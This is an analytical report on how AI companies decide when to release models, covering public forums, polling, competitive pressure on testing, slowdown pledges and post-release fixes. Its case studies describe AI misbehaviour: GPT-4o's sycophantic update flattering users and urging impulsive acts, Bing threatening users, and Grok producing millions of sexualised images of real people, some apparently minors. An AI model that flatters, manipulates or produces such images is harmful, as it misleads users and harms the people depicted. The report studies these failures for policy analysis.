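In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta that its teams had been reviewing the results to help plan future work. Meta now makes the larger claim, in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, that the results influenced foundational choices. That claim is hard to check without knowing which choices they were and what Meta would otherwise have done.

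The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab knew that people wanted to see results. Its announcement of the 2024 findings, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, promised that Meta would disclose more about how it used the findings. In March 2026, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reported that participants wanted AI agents to remember past conversations if users could control this, and called the exercise an important step. It did not identify a product that Meta had changed as a result.

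The 2025 forum, which involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, came closest to the question of release. Participants discussed how companies should develop and deploy agents, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of complex medical and financial ones. A company could act on this by not letting an agent move money until the company had added a step for the user's approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* doesn't report that any of the six companies did this.

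Meta's rules make it unlikely that a forum will ever consider a particular launch. A suitable topic has to affect a whole category of decisions and "not just a single product". This is practical, because a weekend with hundreds of people is an expensive way to settle one feature. But it means the industry's largest programme of public input is designed for general policy, and Meta still decides alone when to release each product.

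### Opinion polls

Politicians may take more notice of polls than companies take of forums, but poll results depend heavily on the question. The NBC exit poll grouped AI with data centres, so someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have given the same answer as someone worried about untested models. The result shows that the subject matters to voters, but it doesn't show what they think about the release of AI products.

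A comment below plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), an online post about the Future of Life Institute's statement, gives more specific figures. Reportedly, 64% of people thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof, and only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". These figures are second-hand, and few people would endorse anything described as fast and unregulated. More might have approved if a pollster had called the same situation "letting companies decide when their products are ready". The figures also concern superhuman AI, so they don't show how long people would wait for an ordinary chatbot.

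The forums provide better evidence of how much people's answers depend on the conditions in a question. In 2025, participants were cautious about using agents for risky tasks, but were more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. In 2023, a majority accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to an AI. A poll that left out these conditions could easily make the public look more hostile to AI than it is.

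A question about testing before release has a similar problem, because nearly everyone is likely to say yes if testing appears to have no downside. A pollster could ask half the sample whether companies should test a model for three more months, and the other half the same question with a reminder that hospitals would have to wait three months for a tool that finds flaws in their software. The gap between the two answers would show how firm the support is. With a random sample of 1,000 people, chance alone can shift a result by about three percentage points either way. Asking more people reduces that error but doesn't correct a misleading question.

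### Objections to public input

**Limited knowledge of AI.** Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, after earlier trials without this filter produced poor responses even though the researchers tried to explain the subject. The Stanford forums had more time to teach people. The share of participants in Spain and the United States who agreed that chatbots copy the biases in their training data was more than 11 percentage points higher after the forums than before.

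Supporters can also reply that experts can measure a model's abilities while the public decides how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. This division of work is sensible but incomplete. Someone who learns how often Astra refused jailbreak requests needs a good deal of help to judge whether the figure is reassuring, and whoever provides that help will influence the judgment.

Public input can be slow. Stanford published its report on the October 2023 forum about six months later, in April 2024. OpenAI launched Astra about four weeks after warning that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* notes that companies are already deploying agents while people debate how much freedom to give them.

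A panel could save time by setting rules in advance. For example, it might decide that software makers should have 60 days to repair their products before the public gets any model that can attack those products. Company staff or officials would then apply the rule to each new model. A standing panel, whose members had already learned the basics, could deal with cases the rule didn't cover. OpenAI sped up its study by letting an AI model propose some of the changes, but acknowledged that people may find an automated process less legitimate.

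Organised groups can dominate a public comment period. A trade association can submit hundreds of pages and campaigners can flood it with comments, while most of the people at risk will not hear about it. Choosing participants by lot makes this much harder, although people can still decline to take part. In the 2023 weekend forum on chatbots, about a third of those interviewed were interested, and 39% of those invited completed it. The polling firm YouGov adjusted the results for age, gender and education, but no adjustment can fully make up for the missing views of people who chose not to take part.

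The organiser can also influence the result. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, OpenAI chose the prompts in its survey, and Anthropic wrote the first 21 statements in its experiment. As a partial safeguard, academics and nonprofits checked the 2025 forum's briefing material for balance. A release panel would need an independent body to choose the question as well. Otherwise a company could ask people how a model should behave without asking whether to release it.

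A company has good reasons not to show an unreleased model to a thousand members of the public, because competitors could learn its plans and attackers could learn which software is vulnerable. The public also gets much of the relevant evidence too late. For example, OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day.

A small panel could promise confidentiality, as jurors sometimes do, and study the test results without using the model. It could publish its recommendation first and the sensitive reasons later. Outsiders would have to trust the panel in the meantime, which gives up some of the openness that makes public input attractive. But OpenAI's August warning about Astra suggests that a company can disclose the general level of danger weeks before a launch.

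The most serious objection, on the evidence so far, is that companies can consult the public without letting it affect their release decisions. After consulting the public, Anthropic added a principle and OpenAI revised some of its rules for model behaviour, while Meta attributes a speech detection tool to a forum. None of the three has identified a release that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of public input. A company may even gain credibility by consulting people about minor questions while deciding the important ones itself.

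The usual reply, that these programmes are young and the companies had to learn how to run them, was fair in 2023 but is less so after several rounds. A company could show good faith by promising in advance to answer each recommendation in public, with reasons for any it rejected. OpenAI did some of this in 2025. A stronger promise would be to postpone a release for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, if two-thirds of a panel voted against it, with the company still making the final decision.

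### How to test whether public input helps

None of the company experiments involved a release decision, so they can't show that public input improves those decisions. A proper trial would need a company to give a citizens' panel and its safety staff the same evidence before each of several launches. Each group would write down the harms it expected and whether it would release the model. Six months after each launch, independent researchers would compare the two lists of harms with what had happened.

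The panel would have been useful if it predicted real harms that the staff had missed, without raising too many false alarms. Using two panels for each launch would also show whether the answer depended on who was chosen. To find out whether a panel's objections were right, the company would have to go ahead with some launches the panel opposed, so the first trials should probably involve hosted products whose faults the company can correct quickly.

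A panel also has to be useful enough to justify the delay. In the earlier example of the hosted assistant, a month of waiting cost $20 million and a fault did $200 million of damage. A two-week panel would cost about $10 million in lost benefit, so it would need at least a 5% chance of catching a fault that the staff had missed. For the open-weights model, where a fault did $5 billion of damage, a 0.2% chance would be enough.

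Legitimacy needs a different test, because a fair process can produce a bad decision. Researchers could ask people outside the panel who disagreed with its recommendation whether they accepted the decision as fair, then ask the same question of people who disagreed with a launch the company decided on alone. If the panel made no difference to the answers, the argument from legitimacy would be much weaker in practice than in principle.

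## Whether competition shortens testing

A company testing a model usually knows that rivals have comparable models nearly ready. Critics of early release often assume that this pressure makes companies test less. The reasoning is sound, but the effect is hard to confirm because companies seldom publish how long they tested.

### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model, which they can test for either one month or three. The market is worth $100 million in profit. If both launch at the same time, each earns $50 million. If one launches two months earlier, it earns $70 million and the other earns $30 million.

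A company that tests for only one month creates a 15% chance of a serious accident. An accident would cost both companies $100 million each, because customers would lose trust in AI generally. Each short test therefore costs each company $15 million on average. The table shows the companies' expected profits.

| | B tests for three months | B tests for one month |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for three months | A $50 million, B $50 million | A $15 million, B $55 million |
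| A tests for one month | A $55 million, B $15 million | A $20 million, B $20 million |

Whether B tests for one month or three, A earns $5 million more by testing for one month than for three. B faces the same choice, so both test for one month and earn $20 million, although both would have earned $50 million if they had both tested for three. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The outcome depends on the dollar amounts. A short test gains a company $20 million in sales and costs it $15 million in accident risk. If launching first were worth only $10 million, or if courts made a company pay another $10 million on average for its own accidents, both companies would test for three months.

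Companies also launch many models. If B can see that A tested briefly, B can do the same from then on. A would then gain $5 million on the first launch and lose $30 million on each later one. Rivals can therefore keep testing for a long time without a formal agreement, but only if they can see how long the others test, which AI companies mostly can't.

### Sell first, fix later

A software company may have reason to release early even without a rival. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2003), Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled a company that can release a faulty program and pay to repair it later. A patch costs about the same to develop for a thousand users as for a hundred million, because each extra copy costs almost nothing. The version published in 2006, *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later*, concludes that a larger market gives a company reason to release earlier and with more faults.

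For example, suppose a patch costs $5 million and launching a month early earns $1 per customer. The early launch earns less than the patch costs if there are 1 million customers, but ten times as much as the patch costs if there are 50 million.

In the economists' model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer faults than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more faults at first, but the company spends more on patches. Competition can therefore shorten testing and still leave customers better off, because they get the product sooner.

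The model suits a hosted chatbot but is much less suitable for open weights, or for a fault that lets criminals steal medical records before the company can repair it.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

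The result depends on the number of teams, n, the enmity between them, e, and the maximum possible capability, μ. Enmity is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and when μ is small, cutting precautions is a good way to win.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), which gives

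probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the probability is zero. The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
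| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results are not forecasts, but they suggest that a disaster is more likely when there is more hostility and, in most cases, when there are more teams. Less obviously, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they are, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. AI companies can usually tell how close their rivals are from published test scores. In November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

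The two models of rivalry differ on the value of information because one concerns information about a rival's testing and the other concerns information about its progress. A company that knows its rival is testing carefully can take the time to do so too, but it may hurry if it knows the rival has nearly caught up.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI matters. This describes today's market poorly, since several companies sell similar models and either make a profit or hope to. The assumption may fit better if companies believe that the first AI able to improve itself will give its owner a lasting lead.

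### The record from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times later reported that executives had ordered the launch about two weeks earlier, partly because some of them feared a rival would release a chatbot first. They also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. ChatGPT used an older model, so the hurry probably shortened work on the product more than study of the model.

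Google had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had been reluctant to release it, partly because it had more reputation to lose than a small company. After ChatGPT became popular, Google declared a "code red". In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster reviews. This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch led a company to shorten its checks.

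Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI principles, had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the day after Google's announcement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days, Bing had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns. The company clearly wanted to challenge Google, but the episode does not show how long Microsoft would have tested Bing without a rival.

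OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's long-term safety research, resigned the week GPT-4o came out. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's priorities in general.

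In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Sam Altman called the competition invigorating and wrote on X, "we will pull up some releases." He did not mention testing. A company can launch a product earlier without testing it less, by finishing it sooner or dropping a feature.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR, one of the outside groups, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

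In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own in response to Google's success with Gemini 3. He ordered daily calls and moved staff to ChatGPT, according to *AI Roundup 147*, a newsletter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for the release date, because the company had been working on the model for some time.

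### The releases of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, as IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* noted. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days. The dates come from the trade blog TecAdmin (2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Company | Models |
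|---|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counted 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November, or about one a week. This pace doesn't show how long each model was tested, because a company that releases a model every month could still test each one for six months by working on several at once.

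The models' training data gives a better clue. According to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge ends on 18 May 2026, and Fable 5.2's ends in June. OpenAI therefore had six months to finish training and testing its model before launch, and Anthropic had about five. Neither company can have tested its finished model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The dates do not show how much of the difference is due to competition.

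Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A company's own documents are generally the best source, followed by named witnesses and then anonymous reports.

| Event | Kind of evidence | Does it concern the length of checks? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Anonymous report | Only indirectly |
| Google's "green lane", 2023 | Document, described by a newspaper | Yes |
| Bard, 2023 | Anonymous report, with a reply from a named manager | Partly |
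| Bing, 2023 | Named witness | No |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous report, which OpenAI disputed in part | Yes |
| Response to DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Named witness | No |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Anonymous report, and a document from METR | Yes |
| "Code red" and GPT-5.2, 2025 | Press reports of a memo, and a named witness | No |
| The releases of November 2026 | Documents | Only an upper limit |

Competition affects launch dates, as Altman has said. It probably shortens testing too, but much of the direct evidence comes from anonymous sources, and most of it concerns OpenAI. There is also too little evidence to show whether testing has become shorter across the industry since 2023.

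### Commitments that depend on rivals

Two companies' safety policies address competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

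In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The reasoning is similar to A's in the two-company game. If B will test briefly anyway, A loses sales by testing longer and still cannot prevent an accident caused by B. A careful company might also lose its influence over the industry. But leading companies are seldom far apart, so a promise to pause only when significantly ahead will rarely apply. In June 2026, Anthropic made another pledge to slow down, provided every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

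These policies are good evidence that companies expect rivals to influence their safety decisions. OpenAI's conditions make its clause harder to abuse, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

### Delays, failed launches and faster tests

Companies sometimes delay releases for safety testing even when a rival is close. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 but held back a more powerful mode, Deep Think, for more safety testing, as *AI Roundup 145* noted. Subscribers got it a few weeks later, around the time OpenAI declared a code red. OpenAI postponed an open-weights model in the summer of 2025 to run more safety tests.

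In 2026 the delays grew longer. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by several weeks, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

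These cases show that a company can resist the pressure, especially when a model is dangerous or the company cannot recall it. But they may give too favourable a picture, since a company is more likely to announce longer tests than shorter ones.

A failed launch can also be expensive. In February 2023, Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in a Google advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will not buy a dangerous product, according to the French news report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* from Clubic.

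That argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, such as Bard's mistake, but less so for dangers to people who never use the product.

Automation is the best innocent explanation for shorter testing. If software can do in one night the testing that took staff a month in 2023, a company can test more in fewer days. But running the usual tests faster might not reveal the kind of dangerous capabilities that testers reportedly found in GPT-4 after two months.

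### Attempts to slow down together

If competition makes every company hurry, the obvious remedy is a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this work. The signatories included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. A statement signed by so many named insiders is better evidence of the pressure than anonymous reports, although it concerns the pace of research and not the length of tests.

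On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

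The evaluators could solve part of the problem in the two-company game by showing each company whether its rivals had kept their promises. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

An agreement between AI companies to slow down may violate US antitrust law. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI could be treated as an agreement to limit output or innovation. Customers would wait longer for better products, as they might under a cartel.

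Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told reporters that the companies had made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have talked about joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a side effect, Clubic reported.

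Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, a senior Justice Department official, offered to meet any company with a concern. Government guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the guidance does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can therefore probably warn each other about a jailbreak, but agreeing on a launch date would be legally riskier.

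*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four subscribers to AI products have filed a proposed class action over the alleged agreement, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

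Another danger is that AI companies that agreed to test for at least two months might come to treat two months as enough. Something similar happened in Europe, where car makers that had worked together on cleaner engines agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

The September endorsements did not prevent the launches of November. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can help build its successors. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. By December 2026, Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version of this rule. It would give the company more time to test a model before much of its internal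 use, but it does not require a longer wait before release.

Anthropic also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, but accepts that the company probably rescheduled something, since it had disclosed a delay to investors and lying to them would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

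David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" that would favour large companies. Others want a much longer slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic agreement would not be enough.

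Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, had named competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as the main obstacles. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment sets a minimum testing time.

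### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could learn much more if companies kept a short record for each model and gave it to an auditor. It would need to include:

- the day the company stopped changing the model
- the days on which staff and outside testers began and finished
- the hours of work and computing power they used
- the tests they had planned but not finished by the launch
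- every change to the launch date, with the reason
- the serious faults that came to light in the next six months

To find out whether competition shortens testing, researchers could compare models that were already in testing when a rival launched a product by surprise with similar models tested in the months before. This would be a better test than comparing busy and quiet years, which would be misleading because models and testing methods also change over time. If companies normally tested for 60 days but cut this to 40 after a surprise launch, competition would be the likely reason.

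The other entries would show whether those 20 days mattered. If testers had finished everything they planned and no more faults than usual appeared after release, the company had probably just worked faster. If they had left tests unfinished and more faults appeared, competition had probably made the product less safe. Even in a year with 44 major models, few are flagships still in testing when a rival launches, so auditors would need to combine records from several companies over several years.

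## Whether corrections after release come in time

A patch does nothing for the people a fault has already harmed. One way to judge whether it came in time is to estimate how many harmful outcomes happened before it worked:

exposure = users × harmful outcomes per user per day × days until the patch works

In the earlier rule for deciding whether to release now or wait, H is the harm that occurs before someone fixes a fault. It equals exposure multiplied by the average harm from one outcome.

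In an invented example, a chatbot has 1 million users a day, and a fault harms one in 100,000 of them each day. That makes 10 harmful outcomes a day, or 100 if the company takes ten days to fix the fault. If the number of users doubled every day instead, the chatbot would have 16 million users on the fifth day and 512 million on the tenth, so the calculation would have to add up the users for each day.

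| Harmful outcomes before the patch | Patch after 5 days | Patch after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 million users | 50 | 100 |
| Doubling every day from 1 million | 310 | 10,230 |

The company with the growing chatbot can work twice as fast as the other company and still cause three times as much harm. About half of that harm happens on the last day before the patch, so delaying the patch by one more day would roughly double the total.

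The days until a patch works include the time it takes for someone to notice the fault and for the company to decide how to respond. If the company hosts the product, changing the software is often the quickest part. The rate of harmful outcomes is the hardest number to find, because a company can count its users but seldom knows what they do after they close the chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

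On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, a fault known as sycophancy. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

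This update went through OpenAI's usual checks, although the company had reportedly hurried its safety tests before GPT-4o's launch in 2024. The automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for launch measured it.

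OpenAI had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The update reached all ChatGPT users by Friday 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported complaints from users and outside experts that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted for it. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff agreed that something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted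 about five days.

It is hard to say whether five days was quick enough, because nobody knows how often the updated model led users into serious mistakes, such as giving up a medicine. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 100 million of them used the updated model each day, a daily rate of one serious mistake per million users would have produced 500 over the five days, while a rate of one per 100 million would have produced five.

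OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the numbers looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

### Grok's image editing

The company xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, so a user can reply to a stranger's photograph by asking Grok to change it, and everyone can see the result.

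On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users were already asking Grok to put women in bikinis, and these requests had increased throughout December. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

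That is about 14 times the earlier pace. If the share of harmful images stayed the same, a patch would have had to arrive within about 15 hours to keep the total harm to what nine days at the earlier pace would have caused.

Three groups independently counted the sexualised images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gave the first count, for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published theirs later in January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's estimate of the total.

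| Who counted | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | A Google AI model described each image, and a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content, and journalists checked a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
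| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million, including about 23,000 of children |

The percentages differ partly because they use different definitions. The CCDH included men and counted swimwear as revealing clothing. Its figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. None of the definitions depends on whether the person in the image had consented to it, but Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies in which users called on Grok were to somebody else's post.

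X first limited image creation to paying users, on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users had made 22% of the images before then, so the limit reduced the number of images, but paying users could still create them. On 14 January, X added limits on editing real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by then. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

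The separate Grok app and website were slower to change. AI Forensics found on 20 January that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) says Reuters also obtained such images in tests, after telling Grok that the people had not consented.

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January.

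X's own restrictions stopped most of the images on the platform before any of these investigations reached a finding. The pressure probably helped, since the stricter limits came two days after the first countries blocked Grok. In October 2026, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It had no power to investigate image creation in the separate app, but it says the company restricted the app after the two discussed it.

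A Dutch court was the first in Europe to issue a binding order against an AI image generator over images of this kind. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI argued at the hearing that it had tightened its safeguards in January, could not stop all abuse, and should not pay for what malicious users did. On 26 March, the court prohibited Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their consent. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Offlimits (2026) says the order effectively applies worldwide because Grok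 doesn't check where the people in the photographs live.

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the surge. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another law. An existing law required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok.

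The fault would have been easy to find before release. Users did not need a jailbreak, because simple requests worked. In *Grok'd*, the research group CIR reports that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade people, so a basic filter could have blocked many of them. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

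It is also unclear how far xAI considered this a fault at first, and the case for correcting products in use depends on the company wanting to correct them. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult images in August 2025, and Musk drew attention to the bikini pictures.

Deleting the images could not fully undo the harm. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and people could still open some of the deleted ones through a direct link. X also cannot control copies that people have saved.

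### Lawsuits over chatbots

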